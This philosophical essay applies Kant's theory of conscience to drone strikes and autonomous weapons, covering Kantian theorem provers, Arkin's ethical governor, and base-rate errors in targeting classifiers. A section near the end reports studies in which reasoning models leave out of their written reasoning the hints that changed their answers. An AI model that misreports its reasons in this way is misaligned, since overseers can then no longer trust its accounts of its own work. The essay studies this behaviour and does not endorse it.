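In his book on religion Kant asks for more, saying that in conscience "reason judges itself" on whether it has examined the person's actions "with all diligence" (6:186). The officer can easily tell whether he considered the people in the house at all, but it is harder to tell whether he considered them carefully enough, and he could make an ordinary mistake about that. Kahn observes in the paper that diligence is a legal notion, usually found in negligence cases, and that Kant leaves unclear how much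 is required. Some of Kant's remarks suggest that one must be certain before acting, which would be a severe demand on anyone who orders a strike.

Kant holds that if someone knows he has acted in accordance with his conscience, nothing more can be required of him as far as guilt or innocence is concerned (6:401). Suppose the officer had sent the drone, watched the house for an hour, questioned the informant again and found no sign of the family. Ordering the strike would still have been a terrible mistake, but on this view he would not be to blame for it.

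To explain why, Kahn uses Kant's phrase about a judge "in the last instance". A supreme court can make mistakes, but the legal system has to treat its rulings as final, because otherwise it could never close a case. Similarly, if the officer could judge his own case as well as possible and still be guilty without knowing it, he could never be finally accountable for anything. Kahn admits that readers not already sympathetic to Kant will probably reject this. They might say that people are often guilty without knowing it, and that the farmer's widow need not accept the officer's ruling on himself.

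The requirement of diligence makes Kant's conclusion less lenient than it first appears. Kahn gives the example of someone who shoots a friend dead in an April Fool's prank because he never checked whether he was holding a toy gun or a rifle. The prankster sincerely believed the prank was harmless, but he has what Kahn calls a negligent conscience. If the officer ordered the strike on a hunch, his sincerity would not excuse him either.

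### Whether conscience judges acts at all

Kant seems to give conscience two different things to judge. In the court passage, it judges the person's act. But at 6:186 he says that reason judges actions as cases under the law, and conscience judges only how reason has done this.

Kahn's paper assigns conscience two functions. Through the duty function, a person judges whether he has done his duty and so whether he deserves blame. Through the moral reflexivity function, he judges whether he has examined the matter. Kahn compares the reflexivity function to the bell on a microwave because it indicates that practical reason has been in use. He thinks Kant claims infallibility only for this function, once diligence has been set aside. On this reading, the officer can be wrong about whether he did his duty but not about whether he asked himself what it was.

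Thomas Hill, Wood, Timmermann and Ware also combine the two levels, though they differ about where error is impossible. Timmermann thinks a person cannot be mistaken about whether he acted in line with what he took reason to command. Hill holds something similar, but only about the act as the person conceives it. According to *An Erring Conscience is an Absurdity* (Knappik and Mayr, 2019), he attributes any remaining mistake to memory or self-deception instead of conscience. For Wood, conscience is reflection that uses moral judgements to reach a verdict of guilt or acquittal. Ware, like Kahn, limits infallibility to the second-order question.

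Knappik and Mayr reject this whole approach. They argue that around 1790 Kant stopped thinking of conscience as a judge of acts. In his lectures of the 1770s and 1780s, he had largely followed the textbooks of Alexander Baumgarten, for whom conscience applies a law to a deed, as a syllogism applies a general premise to a particular one. Such a conscience can err, since either premise may be false. The officer might have the wrong rule about warning civilians, or the wrong facts about the house. But in the lectures of 1793–94 Kant criticises Baumgarten by name for confusing conscience with the ordinary power of judgement, and calls the distinction between a correct and an erring conscience "totally false". Knappik and Mayr conclude that Kant no longer saw acts as the object of conscience, so the old sources of error no longer applied.

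They have to explain why the *Metaphysics of Morals*, published several years after this supposed change, still describes conscience as judging acts. They call the court passage a relic of Kant's earlier view. They point out that he follows Baumgarten so closely there that he treats conscience under the heading of a duty to oneself, although earlier in the same book he had denied that there is a duty to have a conscience. They also propose a new translation of a phrase at 6:400. In the usual English version, practical reason holds a person's duty before him "for his acquittal or condemnation", which suggests that his conduct is being judged. The German can also mean that practical reason reminds him of his duty to acquit or condemn.

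The translation is possible, but it has the serious drawback of treating Kant's fullest description of conscience as a leftover. The combined reading also has difficulties, because Kant says outright at 6:186 that judging acts is not the role of conscience. Neither reading fits every passage, and Kant may not have been consistent.

The officer's case comes out much the same on either reading. Knappik and Mayr agree that an act is wrong if the person has not examined it conscientiously, even though conscience does not judge the act directly. An order the officer gave without proper thought would therefore be wrong even if the informant had been right and the bomb had killed only the mortar crew. He would still have risked the lives of whoever was in the house, and the good outcome would have been luck.

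### The objection from self-deception

Kant's doubts about whether people know their own motives also raise a problem for his account of conscience. In the *Groundwork* (4:407) he blames the "dear self", which even strenuous self-examination never fully uncovers. Surprisingly, he still trusts the same people to judge whether they have examined their own conduct honestly.

Kahn replies that Kant is pessimistic only about knowing our motives. The officer may never know whether he ordered the strike to protect his soldiers or to impress his general, but he can still assess whether the order was permissible. The same distinction applies to the merchant, whose prices were honest whatever his motive.

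According to Knappik and Mayr, this separation often fails, because what a person may do can depend on his reason for doing it. In their example, someone tells a friend that the friend's paper is no good. He does nothing wrong if he wants to spare the friend embarrassment, but he acts wrongly if he wants to enjoy the friend's discomfort. The officer might similarly have bombed the house to stop the shelling or to avenge a dead comrade. A maxim includes an end, so these are two different maxims, and perhaps only one is permissible. If the officer cannot tell which he acted on, he may not be able to tell whether he did his duty.

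Ware gives a different answer, based on Kant's distinction between truth and truthfulness. The dear self can tamper with the evidence a person brings before the court, so his conclusions about his conduct may be false. But Ware thinks it cannot corrupt his awareness of having examined that conduct. Knappik and Mayr object that infallibility also requires that everyone who believes he has examined a question carefully has done so. This does not follow, even if everyone who examines a question carefully is aware of doing so. The officer could glance through the informant's file, skip the page that worried him, and persuade himself that he had studied it. Ware treats the carefulness of the assessment as secondary to the basic awareness of making it, but for the people in the farmhouse, the carefulness is what matters.

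Knappik and Mayr defend a version of Kant's claim that depends on his unusually strict notion of a moral judgement. On their reconstruction, someone makes such a judgement only if he has a view about whether the act is permitted, is certain of it, and bases it on a diligent examination of the case. They give the example of a soldier who is ordered to imprison civilians and knows the orders may be illegal. Until he has thought that question through, nothing he concludes counts as a moral judgement in Kant's sense, even if he happens to be right.

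The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A person always knows whether he holds a view about an act. Knappik and Mayr take this assumption from Kant and admit that most philosophers now reject it.
2. To be certain is to be, as far as one can tell, rationally compelled to hold the view. A person who believes that he is not certain is therefore right, because the belief is itself a form of doubt.
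3. If he cannot decide whether he is certain, he has doubts, so again he is not certain.
4. If he believes that he is certain but also has a feeling of doubt, he is mistaken. But in a rational person this conflict cannot last, because he will give up either the belief or the feeling.
5. Someone who is certain sees no need for any further examination, so as far as he can tell he has been diligent.
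6. Therefore, apart from brief conflicts, he cannot be wrong about whether he has made a moral judgement.

The defence depends mostly on the phrase "as far as he can tell". An officer who had gradually silenced his doubts about the informant could be certain in this sense and count as diligent, although an outsider would call him reckless. Knappik and Mayr accept that people can manipulate themselves into certainty in this way, at least in less dramatic cases. Kant, discussing an inquisitor who condemns a heretic, denies that such a man could have been entirely certain. Knappik and Mayr's defence makes Kant's claim plausible only by treating it as a claim about how things seem to the person, so it gives no assurance that he considered everything he should have.

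It also fails for the officer's review the following morning, as Knappik and Mayr themselves say. While deciding, he could notice whether he still had doubts, but now he has to remember whether he had them, and he may misremember. He may sincerely recall spending fifteen minutes on the aerial photographs when the computer log shows that he opened them for forty seconds. What he has learned since can also mislead him. If he discovered a year later that the strike had been justified, that would not show that he had acted conscientiously. So a commander can probably use her conscience most reliably just before she gives an order, when she can still act on a doubt.

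### Nobody can be another's conscience

Suppose a colleague had overheard everything the officer said that night and knew all his beliefs and principles. Kahn grants that such an observer could, in principle, answer both questions about the officer, whether he did his duty and whether he took enough care. The colleague might even answer them better than the officer. But the colleague would not be exercising conscience, because conscience in Kant's sense judges only the person whose conscience it is. Kahn concludes that nobody can be another person's conscience.

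Several people had a part in the strike, and each has a different deed to judge. The legal adviser who approved it can ask whether she read the file properly before she signed. The pilot can ask whether he noticed anything that should have made him turn back. If both acquit themselves, the officer is no closer to an acquittal, because neither has judged whether he should have sent the drone. A board of inquiry can punish or clear him, and he may learn new facts from its findings, but it cannot make the judgement Kant has in mind, which the officer has to make about himself.

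Kant does not apply this to delegation in his passages on conscience, so what follows is a reconstruction. Suppose the officer had told a lieutenant to find the mortar crew and decide which building to bomb. He could then judge whether he had chosen a competent lieutenant and instructed her clearly, and she could judge whether she had examined the farmhouse carefully enough. The officer has delegated the choice of target, but the lieutenant's own conscience can still call her to account for it.

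The commander who activates the loitering drone can also judge herself. She can ask whether she studied the test results, whether she knew how many civilians lived in the area, and whether she could have waited. But she cannot ask whether she took enough care in deciding to attack a particular man, because she never made that decision. If the drone has no conscience, nobody can ask that question about themselves. A critic of autonomous weapons can argue that this self-judgment is lost when a machine selects the target, even if the machine chose accurately and the commander was careful about everything she did decide.

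A defender of the drone could answer that the commander's deed was activating it, and that she had to be diligent only about that deed. An artillery officer who shells a trench does not examine the case of each soldier in it, yet few people would say that he has left those deaths without a judge. The critic then has to show that choosing each target is a separate decision that a person must make and answer for. Kant's account of conscience does not supply that premise, because the inner court can try a deed only after judgement has imputed it to someone.

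## Machines built to follow duties or to have a conscience

The drone in these examples never tests a maxim or judges itself, but researchers have tried to build machines that do something like both. Some translated Kant's categorical imperative into logic so that a computer could apply it. Others wrote software to restrain armed robots and called it an artificial conscience. Both efforts began before today's language models and are now part of the field's history. They remain useful because their designers wrote down every step, so the steps are fairly easy to compare with Kant's.

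### A machine that tests maxims

The universal law formula appeals to programmers because it is formal. It mentions no particular act, so nobody has to give the computer a list of wrongs. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways such a test might work. In the simplest, the computer checks a maxim for consistency and deduces from the facts what to do. In the second, it reasons as people do in daily life and may have to withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new. In standard logic an extra premise never cancels a conclusion, but a program that has classed a truck as a legitimate target must change its answer if the truck turns out to be carrying wounded soldiers. The third treats moral deliberation as something like revising a set of beliefs so that they fit together.

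The first version is the easiest to program, but it may achieve very little. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers warns that a consistency test might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. Such a test would allow a plan to shoot prisoners to save food, because the plan doesn't contradict itself.

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, got further by adopting the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of the formula, in which a maxim fails if it would no longer achieve its goal once everyone acted on it. This reading covers wrongs that everyone could commit without contradiction, such as a mother killing her crying children so that she can sleep. If all mothers did this, her own mother might have killed her as a baby, so she could not count on being alive to sleep.

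Singh wrote the test in dyadic deontic logic, a logic of obligation in which O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B. A maxim is a triple (C, A, G), read as "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". The main definitions are:

1. A person wills the maxim if, in every possible situation where C holds, that person does A.
2. The maxim is effective for a person if G comes about exactly when that person wills the maxim.
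3. The maxim is not universalizable if it stops being effective when everyone wills it.
4. If a maxim is not universalizable, it is prohibited.

The fourth line is Kant's formula, which Singh added to the logic as an axiom. Isabelle, a theorem prover, applies it by searching for a proof that a statement follows from the axioms and assumptions, and it can list the facts the proof used. Singh also found that the axiom leads to contradictions unless it excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast".

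In a maxim of lying, the act is uttering a falsehood, and the goal requires that someone believe it. Isabelle cannot prove whether lying is permissible from this alone, so Singh adds one fact about the world, that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it. If everyone wills the maxim and the circumstances hold, then everyone utters the falsehood, nobody believes it, and the goal fails. The liar has willed the maxim without reaching the goal, so the maxim is not effective. It is therefore not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits it. A joke can use the same false words, but its goal doesn't require anyone to believe them, so the argument for a prohibition does not apply. Isabelle proves that joking is permissible.

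Singh also drew up eight tests from moral intuition and the philosophical literature, including one that obligations never contradict each other. The program passed all eight, while an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two. Singh checked the program against these tests while writing it, so the score is weak evidence about how the program would handle new cases.

The definition of willing is the most doubtful part when measured against Kant. Singh describes willing a maxim as adopting it as a principle to live by, but the formula requires only that someone do A whenever C holds. A stone that falls whenever nothing supports it would meet that condition. The formula omits Kant's requirement at 4:412 that a rational being act on its idea of a law. It also omits the goal, so Velleman's two shopkeepers, who both give correct change, would each count as willing the other's maxim. These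 omissions hardly matter if the program only classifies maxims, but they matter a great deal if someone claims that a machine running it acts on them.

### Describing the act

The proof about lying was short because Singh had already stated the act and its purpose. Singh accepts that turning a real situation into a maxim is an unsolved problem and illustrates it with an AI-operated drone that must decide whether to bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. Before the maxim can be tested, someone has to decide that it should mention the hospital but not the colour of the factory roof.

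A dishonest person can exploit this freedom. As Singh notes, a man called John Doe could write his own name into his maxim as one of the circumstances in which he lies for money. The maxim would then pass the test, presumably because so few people could act on it that others would still trust one another. The test itself cannot support the obvious reply that a man's name is morally irrelevant.

The commander's maxim from the first section has the same problem under Singh's test, though applying the test to it is a reconstruction. The commander sends the drone to clear the area without risking her own troops. If every commander did this, enemy drones would hunt her troops too, so the goal would fail and the maxim would seem to be prohibited. But if she describes the goal as clearing the area without sending troops into it, the goal can succeed even if every army does the same, and the objection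 disappears. The drone, the hour and the deaths are the same in both versions, and a theorem prover could validly prove either verdict.

Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, finds a related difficulty in the laws of war. A command telling a computer to write 0 when it reads 1 leaves nothing to interpret. A rule such as "treat people with respect" covers countless situations it doesn't describe, and legal rules lie in between. Schieman points out that soldiers who break the law can nearly always understand what it required. He also observes that a computer cannot disobey the command about 0 and 1, while a child can disobey a parent's rule about the dishes. This fits Kant's point that "ought" makes sense only for a being that can fail to do what it ought to do.

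Full information would not always solve the problem. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, describe a case in which a robot must release an engineer only if her railway software is harmless. They prove that no algorithm can correctly decide whether the software is harmless for every possible program.

Singh suggested that machine learning might one day help pick out the relevant circumstances. A language model can now write a plausible maxim for almost any situation. But choosing one description over another is a moral judgement, and the machine would have to make it before it could apply Kant's test.

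### A governor and a guilt variable

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, started from the laws of war instead of the categorical imperative. In the Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, his group described its aim as generating "an artificial conscience" for a robot. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006, and it was unclear whether or when the Defense Department would use the result. He hoped robots might one day behave more humanely in war than soldiers do.

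Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the two main parts. The first is an ethical governor, which Arkin named after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It lets an attack go ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

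1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. The attack breaks none of the encoded prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.
3. At least one rule of engagement requires the attack.
4. Some choice of weapon and aim keeps the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the target's military importance.

In one simulation, loosely based on a real event, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers inside a zone where it may attack. Its controller proposes to fire, as it does by default. But the soldiers are attending a funeral at a cemetery, which the software treats as a cultural landmark. Because attacks on targets near such landmarks are prohibited, the governor blocks the attack and sends the reason to the human commander.

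This seems the right result, but the reason is odd. The governor blocked the attack because of where the men were standing, whereas a soldier might have held fire because they were burying a friend. If they had held the funeral in an open field, that prohibition would not have applied, though the risk to any civilians there might still have prevented the attack.

The second part, the ethical adaptor, works after an attack. The robot compares the harm it caused with the harm it had forecast. If the harm exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to a running total called guilt, which human criticism can also increase. Arkin and colleagues took the formula from a psychological model of when people feel guilty:

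Guilt = a × (β − θ)

Here β is a weighted sum of the bad outcomes, and θ is a threshold set for each robot. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the mission becomes more important.

In their example, a robot helicopter carries guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. Each noncombatant death has a weight of 1. Each step by which such deaths exceed what the target's importance allows has a weight of 50, and each step of excess damage to civilian buildings has a weight of 25. The designers stress that these numbers are arbitrary placeholders. The helicopter bombs an enemy unit and expects no civilian harm, but two noncombatants die and a nearby building is badly damaged. Each kind of harm is one step too high. The mission is of medium importance, so a is 0.75, and the worked sum leaves out θ:

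0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

This total exceeds the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disables them for the rest of the mission. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and kills more noncombatants than it had forecast. This raises the total to the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon, although the helicopter can still carry out surveillance. The total cannot fall until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides it.

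On a mission of high importance, a is 0.5, so the same deaths would add only 38.5 to the variable. If the helicopter had correctly forecast the deaths and the damage, its self-assessment would have added nothing, because only a gap between forecast and outcome triggers it.

### Comparing the software with the inner court

Several parts of Kant's court have counterparts here. The encoded constraints serve as the law, and another module checks whether the proposed attack falls under it. The governor acts before the deed, as Kant's warning conscience does, and the adaptor acts after it. Careful conduct during the mission does not lower the guilt total, which is somewhat like Kant's view that acquittal brings only relief.

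The largest gap is imputation. Kant's court has to decide whether the accused is the author of the deed, but the adaptor has no such step. The guilt variable would rise by the same amount whether the robot had misjudged the blast or ground forces had given it false information. It also rises for unexpected harm but not for harm the robot predicted, although an officer who knew that a family was in the farmhouse would be more to blame than one who did not. The designers could reply that the governor already accounts for predicted harm when it checks proportionality. That may be a sensible way to divide the work in software, but the guilt variable then measures bad forecasting more than wrongdoing.

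The software also lacks a second-order judgement. The rule about certainty comes nearest. If the robot cannot identify a target well enough, it can manoeuvre for a better look instead of firing. This improves its first-order judgement about the target, but the system has no way to assess whether it examined the case with proper care. An engineer could add a record of every image the software analysed, which would be more reliable than the officer's memory of how long he had studied his photographs. The record would be good evidence for a judge, but someone would still have to judge whether the examination had been careful enough.

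Nobody can bribe Kant's inner judge, but the robot's operators can override its guilt total, and its designers or commander set the maximum. These are reasonable safeguards for a machine, but they suggest that the adaptor is closer to a safety cut-out than to a conscience. Arkin and colleagues largely agree, stating in a footnote that the robot has no inner sense of guilt and that "guilt" refers only to a variable that changes its behaviour.

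Noto La Diega (2018), in *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, calls the idea a "marketing ruse" meant to make the public accept such weapons. He has a point about the name, which implies much more than the footnote supports. But a misleading name does not show that the governor would fail to prevent unlawful attacks. His five arguments against building ethics into machines vary in strength. He fairly complains that a small group of programmers would choose the values without democratic control. He also argues that too many ethical instructions might conflict and make a machine unreliable, which engineers could test. His claim that ethics is intrinsically human rests on Hume and Mill, who base morality on feeling and desire. Kant rejected that basis, so a Kantian critic would need a different argument.

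### Between conformity and duty

Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, describes such machines more generously, calling them functional moral agents and placing them between conforming to duty and acting from duty. Unlike Kant's merchant, who only follows his own interest, a functional moral agent has to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation and respond by applying a moral norm. She argues that it is an agent in roughly the way a chess program is. The program pursues a goal intelligently, and its programmers, who play much worse than it does, cannot predict or control its moves.

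The category seems useful, because the governor blocked the attack on the funeral by applying a rule about protected places, without any desire for profit. But it would have applied any other rule in the same way. If an engineer had deleted cemeteries from the list of landmarks, the governor would not have detected anything wrong. Misselhorn herself says that these machines are not moral agents in the strict Kantian sense, since they have no will and no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law. She adds that their status depends on human interpretation. If humanity died out, a chatbot for people in mental crisis that kept running would no longer be a moral agent, whereas the last surviving human would still be one.

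Misselhorn thinks functional moral agents are not responsible for what they do, because they lack consciousness and free will. She also argues against letting them kill. Arkin's governor fires only when a rule requires it. She takes this to assume that soldiers can have a moral duty to kill, but she thinks killing in war is at most permissible. Military necessity cannot turn this permission into a duty, because Arkin's design gives necessity five degrees, while a duty either binds or does not. When an attack is merely permissible, someone who can answer for the decision must choose whether to make it.

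This argument has two weak points. First, a soldier who could stop a massacre only by shooting the attacker may well have a duty to shoot, and Misselhorn grants that there is strong moral pressure to kill a hostage-taker if nothing else will free the hostage. Second, Arkin could say that the rules of engagement are orders, not moral duties, and that the commander decided to kill when she adopted them.

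### Whether a truly autonomous machine would be ethical

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker 2018) takes the most optimistic view, in an argument that John Hooker later published with Tae Wan Kim. Hooker thinks that behaviour is an action only if it can be explained both by physical causes and by reasons the agent could give. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation. A household robot might leave the dishes unwashed and explain that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to avoid water. If its owner can regularly make sense of its behaviour in this way, Hooker thinks she may treat it as an agent, even if she could also predict everything it does from its program. He supports this with Kant's remark at 4:458 that the world of understanding is only a "standpoint" that reason takes to think of itself as practical.

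Hooker then argues from agency to ethics:

1. Behaviour is an action only if coherent reasons can explain it.
2. Anyone who takes certain reasons to justify an act must take them to justify it for everyone to whom they apply.
3. The reasons for an unethical act, such as lying for convenience, would defeat themselves if everyone acted on them, so they are incoherent.
4. Therefore unethical behaviour is not action, and a machine that truly acts is ethical.

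The problem is in the third step. A swindler's reasons may fail as a universal law and still explain what he did. He wanted the money, and he expected the lender to believe him because most people keep their promises. A court would accept this explanation and convict him. Kant too treats the false promise as the man's own act, done on a bad maxim. If wrongdoing were not action, we could not hold anyone responsible for it. Hooker accepts something close to this and suggests that ethics would do better without the notion of responsibility. His conclusion also gives engineers no assurance, because a robot that killed civilians would not count as autonomous in his sense.

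Ryan Tonkens, in *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009), concluded that building a Kantian agent would itself breach Kantian ethics. His argument can be reconstructed as a dilemma. If the machine had Kantian autonomy, it would be a person, and the humanity formula would forbid making it simply as a means to its builders' purposes. If it lacked Kantian autonomy, it would not be a Kantian agent at all. Creating a person partly for a purpose is not always wrong, since parents who have children partly to help on the farm do no wrong if they also treat the children as ends. An armed machine with Kantian autonomy is a much clearer case, because its makers would have created a person in order to send it to kill. Hooker's own principles support the same conclusion. He says that the owner of an autonomous household robot may not lock it in a closet against its will while she goes on holiday, as long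 as it is behaving properly. An army that bought autonomous machines would owe them at least the same consideration.

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes acting autonomously, which means working unsupervised within a framework set by others, from having autonomy, which includes being able to question and rewrite that framework. A weapon that only acts autonomously is not a full ethical agent, even if it learns, so the people who command it remain responsible for choices by the weapon that they can neither control nor reasonably predict. A weapon that has autonomy could reject its orders or its basic values. Bellaby doubts that an army would want such a weapon, because he thinks it would be too unpredictable to use.

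Bellaby's second point shows that such a weapon would be inconvenient, not that its decisions would be unethical. Armies use human soldiers even though they, too, can question their orders. A Kantian would add that acting autonomously does not mean acting on a whim. But nobody knows how to check, before arming a machine, that its revised principles could hold for every rational being.

### What language models can report about their own judgements

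A language model can give reasons for almost anything, so Hooker's test now raises the practical question of whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones. Training adds a complication, because a model that learns from human writing and human approval may learn a good deal about what people happen to prefer without being any guide to the ethical principles they can reasonably defend. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) distinguish these two senses of "values".

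Its first-order judgements can also be unstable. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave moral dilemmas to several models and to people. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change when the researchers reworded the same choice. A model might answer "no" both to someone who asked whether to act and to someone who asked whether to refrain. A judgement that depends on the wording can hardly be about the act or its maxim.

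Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models' self-reports by slipping hints into test questions and examining cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so about two-fifths of the time. These omissions look like failures of second-order judgement but may not be by Kant's standard, because the hint is a cause of the answer and Kant doubted that people know what moves them. He claimed certainty only about whether a person had put the question to practical reason at all.

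Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, came somewhat closer to that narrower question. He found the pattern of activity that goes with a concept inside a model, added that pattern to the model's activity, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about a fifth of trials. Those successes suggest that some of the model's reports depend on its internal states rather than just imitating how people talk about themselves. Newer models may do better.

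None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell a careful examination of a moral question from a careless one. Researchers could test part of this by giving a model a file on the farmhouse strike, asking whether it had considered the farmer's family, and then checking whether removing every mention of the family changed its recommendation. If the recommendation never changed, even in cases where the family should have been decisive, the model's claim to have considered them would be weak evidence that it had. The officer who skipped a page of the informant's file and convinced himself he had read it might do no better on such a test, but he could still feel ashamed when he found out.

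## How certain one must be before taking a life

Kant's main example of conscience at work concerns a decision to kill. In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (6:185–187), he describes an inquisitor, a church judge who must decide whether to condemn to death a heretic who is otherwise a good citizen. The inquisitor firmly believes that God permits or even commands him to wipe out unbelief. Kant asks whether an inquisitor who condemns this man has followed a mistaken conscience or shown no conscience at all. He favours the second answer, because anyone could tell the inquisitor that he could never be quite certain he was not doing wrong.

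Kant's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. It is certainly wrong to kill someone for his religious faith, unless God has commanded it in some extraordinary way.
2. The inquisitor knows of such a command only from documents that human beings handed down and interpreted.
3. He therefore cannot be certain that God gave the command, or that he has understood it.
4. Nobody may do what might be wrong.
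5. Therefore he may not condemn the heretic.

Kant thinks the fourth step needs no proof. He quotes it in Latin from the Roman writer Pliny, who advised against doing anything one has doubts about.

Sincerity does not help the inquisitor. Kant says he holds to his faith even to the point of martyrdom. According to a note in Jonathan Bennett's modernised version, *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*, the German could mean that he would put others to death for it or that he would die for it himself. A man ready to die for a belief holds it as firmly as anyone can, but the inquisitor still has only the same documents to support his. Kahn treats him as Kant's example of a negligent conscience.

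Kant compares the inquisitor's command with the one given to Abraham, who in the Book of Genesis prepares to kill his son Isaac because he believes God has told him to. Abraham did not rely on documents, but Kant still thinks he might have been mistaken, even if the command seemed to come from God himself. Abraham could be sure that killing his son was wrong, but less sure whose voice he had heard. Bernard (2015), in *What Did Abraham Actually Know?*, points out that this objection is mostly about what Abraham could know and leaves open whether he should have obeyed if God really had spoken.

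Both men know that killing is forbidden and rely on an exception they cannot be sure of. A commander who attacks people based on a classification is in a similar position. She knows she may not attack people who take no part in the fighting, and each attack depends on the claim that the person targeted is taking part. Kant does not discuss weapons here, so applying the inquisitor passage to targets is a reconstruction. Philosophers who apply his ethics to autonomous weapons have tended to start elsewhere. MacIntosh (2016), for instance, considers elements of law and morality that robots could take part in only if they could set ends and invest emotionally.

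### Probabilism

Kant contrasts his rule with probabilism, a doctrine in Catholic moral theology. He describes it as the view that merely believing an act may well be right is enough to justify doing it. Kahn adds that the doctrine allowed people to follow a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion was more probable. He compares this to leaving an umbrella at home when there is a 75% chance of rain.

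The umbrella example is slightly misleading, because a "probable" opinion here meant one that a person could respectably adopt, not one that was likely to be true. It had decent reasons or learned authorities behind it. *Between Faith and Judgement* (Di Giulio, 2024) traces the word to a Latin verb for approving. A closer military example would be an officer who asks five legal advisers whether he may bomb a bridge while refugees are crossing it. Four say no, but the fifth, who has a good reputation, says yes, and he bombs the bridge on her authority. He knows who is on the bridge, and his only doubt is whether he may attack it.

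Kant thought people used probabilism to deceive themselves, by looking for a respectable opinion that allowed an act they suspected was wrong. He criticises a related trick in religion, the advice to believe too much rather than too little, on the grounds that the extra beliefs benefit the believer if they are true and only inconvenience him if they are false. Kant replies that someone who follows this advice is lying about how certain he is. An army that listed every man it was unsure about as a combatant, just to be safe, would be reasoning in much the same way, except that its mistakes would kill other people.

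### A classifier that is right 95% of the time

Unlike the officer at the bridge, a commander who relies on a classifier is often unsure of the facts. Suppose her drone flies over an area with 1,000 people, of whom 20 are combatants. Its classifier is right about 95% of the combatants and 95% of everyone else. It correctly flags 19 of the 20 combatants, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 people, which is 49. The chance that a flagged person is a combatant is therefore

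19 / (19 + 49) = 19 / 68 ≈ 28%

If the drone killed everyone it flagged, nearly three-quarters of the dead would be people it should have left alone. A commander who knew only that the classifier was 95% accurate might instead expect nineteen out of twenty attacks to hit combatants.

The problem is that combatants are rare in this area. If half of the 1,000 people were combatants, the same classifier would flag 475 of them and 25 others, so a flagged person would be a combatant 95% of the time. A good result on a test range where half the figures are fighters may therefore be a poor guide to how the classifier would perform in a town. Fewer false alarms would also help. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the 980 non-combatants in the original area, it would flag about one of them, and the chance that a flagged person was a combatant would rise to 19 / (19 + 0.98), or about 95%.

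A second check can help if it makes different mistakes. The proposed American Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* supports, would require AI targets to be verified against a non-AI source for five years. Suppose that source were also right about 95% of each group, and its errors were independent of the classifier's. It would confirm about 18 of the 19 flagged combatants and two or three of the 49 others, so combatants would make up about 88% of the confirmed targets, compared with 28% of those flagged. An analyst who watched the same blurred video the software used would probably add much less, because whatever caused the software's error could mislead him too.

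Even the more accurate classifier may not reassure the commander, because she makes only one decision, to activate the drone, and it covers everyone in the area. If each of the 980 people has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999⁹⁸⁰ ≈ 62%

Each flagged person is very probably a combatant, and yet the drone will more likely than not flag at least one person who isn't.

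### Certainty about facts and about permission

Kant's rule could require certainty about the facts, such as that this man is a combatant, or certainty that attacking him is permissible on the available evidence. A person can be certain that an act is permissible without being certain of the facts. A surgeon is never certain that her patient will survive an operation, but she can be certain that operating is permissible if the patient needs it and has agreed to the risk.

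Kant says that a person must be sure the act she proposes is not wrong. Di Giulio cites a passage in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A822–823/B850–851) where Kant compares moral principles to mathematics, in which one must either know or refrain from judging. She adds that, for Kant, uncertainty often remains when people apply those principles to particular cases. Kant seems to accept such uncertainty in punishment, since he defended the death penalty for murder (6:333) although no court can be completely certain what a defendant did.

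The inquisitor doubts a fact, whether God ever gave the command, and Kant treats this doubt as decisive. That seems to count against the view that someone can be certain an act is permitted while doubting a relevant fact. The doubt may be decisive because only a real command from God could excuse the killing, and no moral principle allows a judge to kill a man because God probably wants him dead. A soldier might be able to appeal to a principle that allows for some doubt, such as that he may attack someone in war if, after careful examination, he has no serious reason to doubt that the person is a combatant. If that principle is sound, the soldier can be certain that he may attack while being slightly less than certain that the person is a combatant.

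Kant does not supply a principle for how certain one must be before killing, so a defender of the drone has to argue for one. Hardly any plausible principle would allow an attack at 28%. People will disagree about 95%, and a commander who attacks because she thinks 95% is probably enough is close to probabilism, because she is acting on an opinion about what is permissible. She could learn from more testing how often the classifier is right, but not how often it must be right before she may rely on it to kill.

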